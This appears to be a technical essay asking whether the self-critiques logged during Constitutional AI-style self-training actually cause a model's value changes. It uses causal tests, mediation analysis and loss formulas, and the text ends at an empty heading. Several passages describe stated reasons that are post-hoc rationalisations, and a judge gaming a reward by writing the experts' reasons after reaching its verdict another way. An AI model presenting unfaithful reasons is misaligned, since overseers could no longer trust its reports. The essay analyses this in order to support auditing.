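# Whether Logged Self-Critiques Cause the Value Changes Made by Self-Training

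## The self-training loop, its log and the traceability criterion

A self-training loop is a procedure in which a language model produces or judges the data used to train that model or its successor. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known one, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers write a short list of instructions about good conduct, called principles, and the list is called a constitution. The model criticises its own answers under these principles and rewrites them, and the rewritten answers become training data. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* gives a recipe for running the loop on openly available models. Anthropic still works this way in part. Its models use the current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), to construct training data. Anthropic's post introducing it, *Claude's new constitution*,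 lists responses and rankings of responses among that data.

The loop produces a large log that pairs each rewritten answer with a short critique, which appears to give the reason for the rewrite. Whether these critiques also cause the trained model's preferences and refusals depends on how the training works.

### Fine-tuning, gradient updates and rewards

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and a program builds an answer by drawing one fragment after another. Developers first set the weights by pretraining the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. They can then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with an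 answer, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer to that prompt.

Training changes the model's weights through gradient updates. For each batch of examples, a program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the probability of the target answers. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that makes the targets more probable, and repeats the process with the next batch. Bai and colleagues used batches of 1,024 sequences in their supervised stage, so no update in that stage came from just one critique.

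In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying target answers. A scoring system gives each answer a numerical score, called a reward, and gradient updates make high-scoring answers more likely. The rewards usually come from a preference model, a second network that developers train on pairs of answers and a judge's choice between them. When the judges are people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

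### One turn of the loop

Bai and colleagues start with a model trained to be helpful and little else, which therefore tends to comply with harmful requests. In their worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. A script then adds a fixed instruction asking the model to identify ways in which its last answer was harmful, unethical, dangerous, illegal and so on. The model writes in its critique that the answer is harmful because breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A second fixed instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. In the revision, the model calls the hack an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and warns of legal trouble.

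The script now pairs the original request with the revision to make the training example. It leaves out everything in between, including the critique, which stays in the log.

The critique may not be the source of the change, even though privacy and legality appear in both the critique and the revision. The instruction to rewrite also mentions harm and illegality, so a capable model might well have produced the same two sentences without writing a critique.

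The real run used 182,831 prompts, of which people had written 42,496 and a model had generated the rest. Each prompt went through four rounds of critique and revision, making about 731,000 critiques in total. The script drew one of 16 principles at random for each round. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the helpful model that had written the critiques, on the revisions from all rounds. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary helpful answers, two for each of 135,296 further prompts.

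### Verdicts in place of revisions

In the second form of the loop, the model judges answers instead of rewriting them. The fine-tuned model from the first stage produces two answers to the same prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and a principle, and chooses between the answers. Under one principle, it should choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become a training label. Bai and colleagues collected one comparison per prompt, mixed these comparisons with human judgments of helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the mixture. They then used that model to supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

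The basic version of this second form logs only a principle and a pair of probabilities, with no critique. Bai and colleagues also tried a version in which the feedback model reasons step by step before it chooses, and only that version's log contains anything that could be called a stated reason.

### What the log holds, and what counts as a value change

An entry from the first form holds the prompt, the original answer, the principle drawn for that round, the critique and the revision. An entry from the second holds the two answers, the principle, the verdict and sometimes the reasoning before it. A logged critique is the recorded text about what is wrong with an answer. The principle often appears only in the instruction that prompted the critique, so a log with the critiques but not the instructions would lack the citation.

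The log entries vary in quality. In one sample from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first critique is that the answer gives practical advice on committing a crime, and the revision removes the advice. The second critique describes the new answer as perfect, but the model still rewords it slightly. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though the user never mentioned children.

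All of these entries concern single answers. A value change is something else: a lasting shift in what a model favours, refuses or recommends, measured over many situations, including some that never occurred in training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give a definition that one can compute. Take a topic T, such as immigration, and a set of questions about it that call for a judgment and not just a fact. For each question x, let the model θ write an answer y, and let p(s | x, y, T) be the probability that the answer takes stance s, where s is support, neutral or oppose. The model's value on the topic is the average:

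v(T) = E[ p(s | x, y, T) ], taken over questions x and answers y.

The change between two saved versions of the model is the difference in their average probability of each stance. Bhatia and colleagues measured it by asking 550 questions on 11 topics, collecting five answers to each, and using GPT-4o to classify the stances. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, it hardly moved towards neutrality, but the average probability of a stance supporting immigration rose by 0.15.

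A model that used to explain how to get into the neighbour's wifi and now declines has changed a value, and not just one answer, if it has also become less likely to help someone read a partner's messages or track a colleague's phone. No single log entry records such a change. It can only result from very many examples together, each with its own critique, so anyone who traces a value change to "its" critique has to specify which entries they mean and how those entries combined to produce the change.

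### The criterion and its two readings

The traceability criterion requires every value change in the loop to follow from a logged critique that cites a principle. Similar requirements are common in recent writing on self-improving systems. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, want developers to link each accepted update to its source, the evidence from its evaluation and whatever depends on it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, also from 2026, proposes an append-only, cryptographically signed log of every self-modification, along with every intermediate version of the model and every dataset the system made for its own use. The EU's AI Act has related documentation duties. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns them into questions for makers of hiring software, and lists test logs for planned changes,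 dated and signed by the people responsible.

The words "follow from" can be read in two ways. On the documentary reading, a loop meets the criterion if each value change has a log entry that cites a principle. On the causal reading, a loop meets it only if the reason in the entry produced the change, so the model would have ended up with different values if the reason had been different or absent.

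A decision can have a reason on file that does not explain why it was made, as the U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows. The case concerned a plan to put a citizenship question back on the census. The Secretary of Commerce's recorded reason was that the Department of Justice had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But internal papers showed that he had begun work on the question about a week into his tenure, with no hint of voting rights, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to make the request. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to the agency, though it did not hold the decision itself invalid.

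A post-hoc rationalization is a reason written to fit a decision that something else had already settled. Unlike the Secretary's memo, a model's critique can be one without anyone having planned it. The Court also held that a stated reason is not invalid merely because unstated reasons influenced the decision too. The causal reading should likewise allow a critique to be one cause among several.

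Justice Thomas, dissenting in part, objected that this sort of inquiry would drag courts into endless disputes over motive, and that agencies deserve a presumption of regularity. Developers could raise a similar objection, since storing critiques is easy, while finding out what they did takes experiments on the model and perhaps repeated training runs. The documentary reading avoids that work, but it is too easy to satisfy. The script in Constitutional AI attaches a principle and a critique to every revision, whatever happens to the model afterwards, so the record for this part of the data is complete before any value has changed. (The helpful answers in the mixture, roughly a quarter of the examples if each went in once, have no critique at all.) A good fit between principle and outcome doesn't prove much either. The method in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from finished preference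 judgments, including crowdsourced ones, derives principles that explain them, and checks those principles by having a model reconstruct the judgments from them. The principles can fit well even though they cannot have guided the judgments, which were made first.

### Why the causal reading matters

People want the traceability criterion first for auditing. Bai and colleagues complain that nobody can take in the combined effect of tens of thousands of human preference labels, and they offer a short list of principles and explicit reasoning as a more transparent alternative. An auditor would read the critiques to learn what the training taught, but a critique can mislead about that. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the script had drawn a principle about misogyny for an answer that also helped with a crime. The critique dealt competently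 with the misogyny, but the revised answer still helped with the crime. Nothing is wrong with the log entry itself, yet an auditor who relied on the critique would misjudge what the training pair teaches.

A second use is to let people contest a model's behavior. Suppose a security consultant finds that a model refuses to discuss testing her own router, and traces the refusal to critiques that treat all wifi intrusion as an invasion of privacy. She can argue that the critiques are wrong because the network is hers. Correcting them and retraining should remove the refusal if the critiques caused it. Otherwise, the retrained model will still refuse, even if her argument is accepted.

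The criterion should also help to tell a reasoned revision of values from drift, a shift that no reason brought about. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) argues that values are malleable, and the next essay in the series assumes that some value changes are legitimate and others are not. If the difference lies in how a change came about, a record of reasons helps only if those reasons caused the change. Bai and colleagues report that models they trained too long by the second form became overly harsh, or told users who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Every harmlessness verdict used in training those models had a principle attached, but the record would look the same whether this boilerplate came from a principle about politeness or from a quirk of the preference model.

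A purely documentary log can still expose tampering, supply material for causal tests and, if it includes saved versions of the model, let developers return to an earlier one. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, want reviewers to be able to see what changed and why someone accepted it, but they add that the rationale for a proposed change can look informative without explaining the behaviour in question. They therefore call for tests of faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the output.

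### From principle to behaviour

For a logged critique to cause a value change, its influence has to travel along a chain:

principle → critique → revision or verdict → gradient update → weights → behaviour

The log covers the first three items. The rest happens in the training run, which may never include the critique. In the wifi example, the training pair contains only the request and the revision. Some influences also bypass the critique. The principle includes the instruction to rewrite, so it can shape the revision directly, and the gradient update also uses other data.

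The step from weights to values is the least understood. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, writes that no theory yet explains why training a model on its own preference judgments appears to work for teaching values. He proposes that pretraining has already encoded human values as directions in the model's internal representations, and that a constitution draws them out. If he is right, part of the explanation for a value change is the text the model was trained on before anyone wrote a principle or logged a critique.

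## What it takes for a logged reason to be the cause

A critique can be true and relevant to the answer it criticises, yet have no effect on what the model writes next. Philosophers discuss the same problem in human action, where a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but for a different reason. The best-known statement of the problem is in Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (reprinted in Davidson, 2001).

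Davidson imagines a poisoner who wants to spare Charles pain and also wants him out of the way. Both motives give him a reason to poison Charles, and he may be wrong in sincerely believing that he acted out of mercy. Similarly, asking a model why it changed its answer would not settle which reason caused the change.

### Having a reason and acting on it

In Davidson's analysis, a reason has two parts: an attitude in favour of some kind of action and a belief that this particular action is of that kind. A cook adds sage because she wants a tastier stew and believes that sage will improve it. A logged critique has a similar structure. The principle counts against a kind of answer, such as one that invades privacy, and the critique classifies the answer as one of that kind. But the cook could have had both the desire and the belief even if the sage went in because someone jogged her hand. Her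 reason explains what happened only if it caused it. Likewise, a critique that fits the revision perfectly doesn't explain it if the critique did nothing to produce it.

When Davidson wrote, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. His opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. Davidson answered with the example of a driver who nears a turn, knows that he ought to signal, and raises his arm. His action fits the pattern of signaling, but he may have raised his arm to wave at somebody. A log of critiques also fits each revision into a pattern, by presenting it as an application of the constitution, and it would do so even if none of the critiques had any causal effect.

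*Reasons for Action* (2011) disputes Davidson's answer, arguing that it has obscured the place of the agent's own reasons, and offers a "minimal and formal" account instead. That dispute matters less for self-training, because the causal reading of the traceability criterion is already about causes and does not depend on whether a model has beliefs or wishes. It also does not require a complete theory of training. Davidson points out that he can be certain a rock broke a window because he saw it happen, even if he knows no law that predicts which blows break which windows. Developers cannot watch a critique act on a model, but they can change the critique and see what else changes.

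### Necessity, control and content

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) surveys theories that define a cause as something that can be manipulated to change its effect. In the philosopher James Woodward's version, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention must affect Y only through X. This idea yields three tests for a logged critique.

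Each test has a version that takes little compute and one that takes a lot. In the first, an experimenter edits the critique in one saved entry and has the model rewrite the revision many times, because its output varies between samples. In the second, she edits critiques throughout the log, has the model redo the revisions, repeats the training and compares the values of the two trained models.

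The necessity test removes the critique and checks whether the change disappears. In the wifi entry, the experimenter keeps the request, the answer recommending VeryEasyHack and the instruction to rewrite, but deletes the sentence about privacy and the law. If the model still declines to help, the critique was not necessary for this revision. That is quite likely here, since the instruction to rewrite also pushes the model toward declining, though Bai and colleagues found that revisions were less harmful on average when the model wrote critiques first. A version of the test that takes more compute is to train a model without any critiques and check whether it refuses just as readily when someone wants to track a colleague's phone.

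The control test alters the critique and checks whether the resulting change differs to match. Suppose the experimenter replaces the logged sentence with a complaint that the answer never asks whether the neighbour has agreed. If the critique controls the revision, the model should ask about permission or explain how to request the password. A complaint that VeryEasyHack does not exist should lead it to drop the app, and perhaps to name a real one. Likewise, if logged critiques control what training changes, a model trained on a log full of complaints about missing permission should help people who have permission and decline to help the rest. If the model produces the same refusal whatever the critique says, the critique does not control the revision. Control is more informative than necessity, since a critique can be necessary for a change without determining what the change is.

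The content test checks whether the cited principle causes the revision, rather than the critique's length, tone or mere presence. It needs two kinds of substitute critique. One keeps the meaning and changes the form, by saying that the neighbour pays for the connection, has not offered to share it, and sends private things over it. This version never calls the answer harmful, but if the meaning matters, it should lead to much the same revision. The other keeps the form and changes the meaning, by stating just as sternly, and at the same length, that the answer is harmful because it insults a religion. If the model still responds with the usual refusal about privacy, any accusation would have produced that revision. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) quotes a 1996 American court ruling with a similar test for discrimination, which is whether the employer would have acted the same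 way had the employee been of another race "and everything else had been the same".

The wifi critique also cites two considerations, privacy and legality, which support the same answer. To separate their effects, the experimenter needs questions where they support different answers. Reading a housemate's diary invades privacy but may be legal, while downloading a pirated film is illegal but doesn't invade anyone's privacy. If critiques about privacy caused the value change, training should have changed the model's answer about the diary much more than its answer about the film.

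### When the critique and the revision share a cause

Suppose pretraining has already made the model tend to oppose crime, and the word "illegal" in the script's instructions triggers that tendency. The model then writes a critique about privacy and the law, and it writes a refusal when asked to rewrite its response. The critique and the rewrite agree in every log entry, but neither influences the other. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) calls this structure a common cause, in which a model's written reasoning and final answer are statistically independent given the instruction.

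Agreement between critique and revision, however consistent, is therefore no evidence that one produced the other. The script's random draw of principles works as a randomised experiment on the principle, but it doesn't show whether the critique causes the revision. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives the example of a school programme that works partly by getting students to do more homework. Even if officials assign students to the programme at random, intelligence may affect both how long students study and how well they score, so the correlation between homework and marks mixes the effects of homework and intelligence. In the loop, the model's existing leaning may likewise affect both the critique and the revision.

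The experimenter can fix this by writing the critique herself, so that the model's leaning no longer determines it. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, did the equivalent for written reasoning by replacing GPT-4's reasoning steps with random ones. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 4% on multiplication but stayed above 99% on addition. When the question instead included a hint suggesting a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 83% on addition and stayed about the same on multiplication. Fu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 uses its written steps to work out products, whereas its steps for addition explain an answer it has already reached.

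Training matters too. The same swap cut accuracy on addition from almost 100% to 28% in DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Results like these don't support a general conclusion about "stated reasons", because the structure varies with the task and the model. Still, for a capable model, declining to help with a break-in is probably closer to addition than to multiplication, because it takes little working out. If so, idle critiques are most likely in entries like the wifi one.

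### When the revision would have come anyway

A failed necessity test doesn't rule out the critique as a cause. The critique and the instruction to rewrite may each be enough to produce a refusal, so that removing either one changes little. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Pearl's mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, can be used to quantify it.

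Let the treatment be a principle about harm, compared with an innocuous principle about spelling. The principle affects the revision directly, through the instruction to rewrite, and indirectly, through the critique. An experimenter can combine the two instructions with the two critiques in four ways. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model refuses to help with the wifi at these rates:

| | Critique about spelling | Critique about privacy |
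|---|---|---|
| Instruction to fix spelling | 10% | 70% |
| Instruction to remove harm | 90% | 95% |

Write Y(t, m) for the refusal rate with instruction t and critique m, where 0 stands for spelling and 1 for harm or privacy. Then:

total effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 95 − 10 = 85 points

natural direct effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 90 − 10 = 80 points

natural indirect effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 70 − 10 = 60 points

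The total effect minus the direct effect is 5 points, which Pearl interprets as the part of the effect that requires the intermediate step. The indirect effect of 60 points is the part that the intermediate step can explain on its own. An auditor who only deleted critiques would find the 5-point difference and might conclude that the critiques have little effect, although they raise refusals by 60 points when nothing else raises them.

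The two measures agree when the influences add up, but they can also differ in the other direction. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. Without aspirin the drug has no effect, but aspirin alone may do nothing for him. A critique could likewise pass the necessity test but have no effect without the right instruction next to it.

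In medicine, researchers can rarely measure these natural effects directly, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. This is easier with language models, because an experimenter can save the critique that the model wrote under the principle about harm, go back to the same starting point, and paste it into the run about spelling. She can also restart training from the same weights, though this requires another training run.

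Even so, the 60 points measure what the critique can do in a different setting, and in the real entry the instruction was enough without it. A control test in the real entry is more informative. If an altered critique shifts the revision despite the instruction to remove harm, then the critique has some influence on the revision. Describing the effect in more detail also helps. Davidson argues that even when outside forces would have made a man do what he chose to do, whether he does it intentionally still depends on him. Something similar may hold for the revision. It would have been a refusal without the critique, but its mention of privacy may have depended on the critique, and an experimenter who counts only refusals will miss that.

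### When the critique works by the wrong route

A critique can also cause a value change without being the reason for it. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's desire for the death brought it about, yet it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. In Davidson's own example, the odd step happens inside the person. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains.

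Both sorts can occur in a self-training loop. Suppose a developer filters out any entry whose critique lacks the word "harmful". The wifi critique contains the word, so its revision goes into the training set. Without the critique, the revision would have stayed out. If the filter treats thousands of entries this way, the critiques are necessary for the value change, but the wifi critique's point about privacy plays no part in it. A critique might also act through the model. An accusing sentence, whatever it accuses the answer of, might make the model apologetic and lead it to refuse most things.

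The content test catches both of these, because the stern remark about insulting a religion would pass the filter and trigger the apology just as well. But it only catches routes that somebody has thought to test. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it, and we shouldn't expect a complete list of wrong routes for critiques either. Passing the content test rules out length, tone, keywords or whatever else the experimenter held fixed, but it doesn't prove that the model responded to the principle as a principle.

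### One entry and the sum of many

A value change comes from many thousands of updates, so critiques can pass every test on single revisions and still not cause the overall change. Each critique might completely determine its own revision, so that the model's refusal to help with the wifi mentions privacy, its refusal to help a shoplifter mentions the shopkeeper's losses, and so on. Training on all these revisions may still mainly teach what they have in common, which is refusing. In that case, rewriting the critiques to give other grounds for refusal would change every revision but leave the trained model about as restrictive as before. Learning can also level off early, as Bhatia and colleagues found on immigration, so the later critiques in such a loop could shape their revisions but add almost nothing to the model's values.

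Critiques can also have a collective effect when no single one has a detectable effect. Deleting one critique out of 731,000 and retraining would probably produce no measurable difference, since so many similar entries remain, but deleting all of them may make the change disappear. Weak effects are also hard to detect in a single entry. If critiques raise the refusal rate from 90% to 92%, an experimenter would need thousands of draws from one entry to see the increase reliably, even though it amounts to more than 14,000 extra refusals across the whole log.

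Averaging over entries can also show an indirect effect that no single entry has. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposes that a measure of indirect effects should be zero whenever no individual case has such an effect, a condition that some widely used measures can violate. Suppose half the prompts are about crime and half are about tone. On the crime prompts, the principle changes the critique, but the model refuses whatever the critique contains. On the tone prompts, the model follows its critique closely but writes the same critique under every principle. The principle therefore doesn't work through the critique in any entry. But if an experimenter shuffles critiques among the entries, some crime critiques will end up on tone prompts and change the revisions there, and she will record an indirect effect. She can avoid this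 error by giving each prompt the critique that the model would have written for it under another principle.

### Justifying a change and explaining it

A defender of logged critiques can accept all of this and reply that causes don't matter here. Breaking into a neighbour's wifi does invade their privacy, and that is a good reason for a model not to help, however the model came to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* draws the distinction behind this reply, between normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed, impartial observer, and motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. Either can occur without the other. In an earlier version of the entry, a man called Galahad sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag out of a murderous hatred of Paraguayans, which explains his behaviour but does not justify it.

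The defender is right that a critique can justify a change it did not cause. Such a critique can still help developers decide whether to keep a new refusal, because they need the arguments for it, and an argument is no weaker for being written after the change. But the critique doesn't explain the change, so developers can't use it to predict what the model will do. If a concern for privacy produced the refusals, the model should help the security consultant with her own router. If something else produced them, even sound critiques give developers no reason to expect that.

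A defence also applies to a change only under a particular description. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. These are the same action, but his wish for light is a reason for it only when it is described as turning on the light. Similarly, one training run might teach a model to keep out of other people's networks and also to avoid any question containing the word "wifi". The critique about privacy is a defence of only the first lesson. If the model has also learned to avoid the word, no log entry gives a reason for that, and an auditor will find out only by testing the model.

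## What the gradient update receives from a critique

Most tests of a logged critique need new samples from the model or a new training run. It is easier to check whether the critique acts on the weights directly, because text can do so only if it is an input to the gradient update. Text can be a target, which the model learns to write, or context, which comes before the target and affects what the model learns to write. A judge's opinion can also enter as a number that scales the update. The training method determines whether and how the critique enters the update, and in the best-known method it is not an input.

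### Training on revisions

Let x be the prompt and r the revision. The fragments of text in r, called tokens, are r₁, r₂ and so on. Supervised fine-tuning on revisions reduces a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(rₜ | x, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The loss is zero if the model θ is certain to write exactly this revision, and it grows as the revision becomes less likely. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) write the general loss for supervised fine-tuning this way, as a sum over input-output pairs. In Constitutional AI, the pair is the prompt and the revision, so the formula has no term for the critique.

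Now suppose that, once the model has written all its revisions, someone replaces every critique in the log with a soup recipe. The prompts, the revisions, the helpful answers, the starting weights and the random seeds (which fix the order of the batches) stay the same. In its simplest form, training step k is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

where ∇Lₖ is the gradient of the loss on batch k and η sets the size of the step. The first step gives the same weights with recipes in the log as with critiques, since neither appears in L₁. The second step starts from those weights and uses the same batch as before, so its result is the same too, and so on to the end of the run. Bai and colleagues went through about a million examples once, which at their batch size makes roughly a thousand steps. The two final models are identical. (Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and produce tiny differences,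 but these have nothing to do with the critiques.)

The argument shows that a critique can reach the weights only by changing a revision or by affecting which revisions enter the training set. The same restriction applies between rounds of Constitutional AI. Each round starts from the prompt and the latest revision, so the first critique can influence the fourth revision only through the revisions in between. The argument doesn't rule out that critiques matter. If the recipes had been in place before the model wrote its revisions, the revisions might have been very different, and only experiments on the revision step can settle that.

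A revision can repeat the critique's reason. The wifi revision mentions the invasion of privacy and the legal trouble, so training raises the probability of those words as part of an answer. The token for "privacy" has the same weight in the loss as the token for "strongly". If the critique had also warned that the app might install malware, and the revision had left this out, the model would not have been trained on the warning.

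The principle is missing from the training pair as well. The script drew one of the 16 principles at random for each round, but the trained model gets only the prompt and has to learn a blend. For a single round, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for each revision equals

p*(r | x) = Σₖ Σ꜀ (1/16) · P(c | x, k) · P(r | x, k, c)

where k is the principle and c the critique. The critiques drop out in the summing. If the critiques mentioned privacy twice as often, and the revisions followed them, the blend would shift towards privacy, but the model would have no record of why.

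*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) treats this loss of the critique as the purpose of a closely related method. The method uses a model that has just received a critique to teach the same model without one, so that training "compiles away" the need for feedback.

### Verdicts as labels

In the second form of the loop, the feedback model's probabilities for answers A and B yield a label s, the share that goes to A. The loss of the preference model that learns from these labels usually has this form:

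L = − s · log σ(Δ) − (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(Δ)), with Δ = score(A) − score(B)

The function σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that A is the better answer. The feedback model affects this update only through the number s.

Very different reasons can therefore produce the same update. Suppose answer A to the wifi request suggests asking the neighbour for the password, and answer B recommends VeryEasyHack. One judge prefers A because breaking into a network invades the neighbour's privacy. Another would be glad to see the user break in, but prefers A because VeryEasyHack doesn't exist and asking might work. Both judges return s = 1, but they would disagree if B recommended a working tool.

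These judges are invented, but *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real pair, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini. Both models compared two sets of short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both chose the second set, as human experts did, so they produced the same label. The experts gave four reasons, including that the first set left out the product's name and ran over the limit. o3's reasons matched three of the four, and o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini cited the emoji as a strength, along with the second set's heading, which read "Under 100 Characters", but it did not check the length.

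Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. On comparisons that people had annotated with reasons, the share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. A critique counted as flawed when it had too little in common with the human one, so some may have been sound but made a different point. A flaw in the critique has no effect on the label. *R-Align* (2026) writes the step from judgment to label explicitly, as a parsing function that takes the judge's whole written judgment and returns either a or b.

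Information theory puts a limit on what gets through. If the label is binary, then for fixed answers and fixed starting weights

I(c ; θ′) ≤ H(s) ≤ 1 bit

Here I(c ; θ′) measures how much a change in the critique c can show up in the updated weights θ′, and H(s) is the uncertainty in the label. Even if a judge writes 200 words, a binary label passes at most one bit of them to the preference model. As binary labels, all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would fit into about 23 kilobytes, roughly the size of a 4,000-word plain text file. A soft label such as 0.73, rounded to two decimals, has 101 possible values and so holds under seven bits, all of which measure how strongly the judge prefers A.

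Labels made with written reasoning were even coarser. When the feedback model reasoned step by step, it usually named the better option before giving its probabilities, which then came out close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues found that models trained on such labels learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 20 and 80 percent helped slightly, and 40 to 60 percent helped more, so they used the narrower range. When the preference model scores the two answers equally, the push on their difference is s − 0.5 for a label s, so cutting a label from 0.99 to 0.60 reduces the push from 0.49 to 0.10. A very strong argument for A and a fairly good one both end up as 0.60, so the only version of this method that logs reasons makes the least use of their strength.

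The one-bit limit applies to each comparison, but a preference model learns from many comparisons. If the data include pairs in which the hacking advice would work, the two invented judges give those pairs opposite labels, and the resulting preference models will differ. Labels can therefore convey a reason to the extent that it changes verdicts on the pairs in the data. An auditor who reads only the critiques won't know whether the data include any pair on which the stated reason and its rivals would lead to different verdicts.

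### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, the update for the model's own answers y follows the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ A · Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

J is the average reward, E is an average over prompts and sampled answers, and A, the advantage, is how much better the answer scored than expected. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers to the wifi request score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the last one less likely. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) points out that A is the same for all tokens of an answer.

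If a judge writes a critique to arrive at the reward, the critique affects this formula only through A. In Constitutional AI, the critique's effect is even less direct because the rewards come from the preference model. For harmlessness, Bai and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the prompts from the earlier stages and on 491,142 new ones. The feedback model had never compared answers to the new prompts, which made up almost three quarters of the total. Even on the old prompts, the model wrote new answers during training, and the preference model scored them by extrapolating from the labels it was trained on. Most of these updates therefore have no log entry about the same prompt, let alone the same answer.

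*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that supervised learning can absorb information in proportion to the number of tokens in an example, while a policy gradient gets roughly one bit per answer, however long the answer is. A run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 answers to each would therefore take in about 320,000 bits. To test this, the company froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained an add-on with 3 million parameters. In reinforcement learning, training the add-on worked as well as training all the weights.

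Rewards can change a model a lot even though they carry few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that if only the number of bits mattered, repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers should easily beat reinforcement learning, but in practice it does worse. The bits limit how much the reward can specify, but the behaviour comes from answers the model could already write, and a small signal applied many times can select strongly among them. A large value change can therefore follow from rewards that contain almost no information about anyone's reasons, which makes the log's omission of the remaining causes more serious.

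Reasoning that the trained model writes itself, however, is part of y. If the model writes a critique and then an answer, a good score makes both more likely. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) describes the problem that every token gets equal credit, regardless of what it contributed. An irrelevant remark before a high-scoring answer therefore also becomes slightly more likely.

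Over many samples, though, most of this cancels. Suppose the reward depends only on the answer, and the critique c has no effect on the answer. Then the advantage is independent of the critique, and the average push on the critique is

E[ A · ∇ log p_θ(c | x) ] = E[A] · E[ ∇ log p_θ(c | x) ] = 0

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible critiques add up to one, so none can rise unless others fall. Remarks about the weather, for example, precede bad answers as often as good ones, so the updates that make them more likely and less likely cancel out on average. A run with few samples per prompt may still leave some critique habits that don't affect the answers. Updates to the answer can also change the critique, since the same weights produce both.

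Reinforcement learning tends to favour critiques that affect the score, which supports reasoning the model writes for its own use. But it favours them regardless of whether they affect the score for good reasons. If refusals score well, a stern critique that makes the model refuse everything earns as much credit as a sound one.

The balance also fails when the scoring system scores the critique itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues train judges with a reward that multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for how well the written reasons match those of human experts. This raised the match from 25% under verdict-only training to 37%. The critique's content now affects the update, but the judge can earn the extra reward by reaching a verdict some other way and then writing the experts' reasons.

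Developers can also exclude a critique from the credit. In *ReLook* (2025), a model receives feedback from a separate critic model as it writes web pages. *ReLook* sets the advantage of every feedback token to zero and uses a separate loss with a small weight to train the model to write such feedback. The feedback stays in the context for the code that follows, so it still affects how the model learns to write that code.

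### Training on the critique itself

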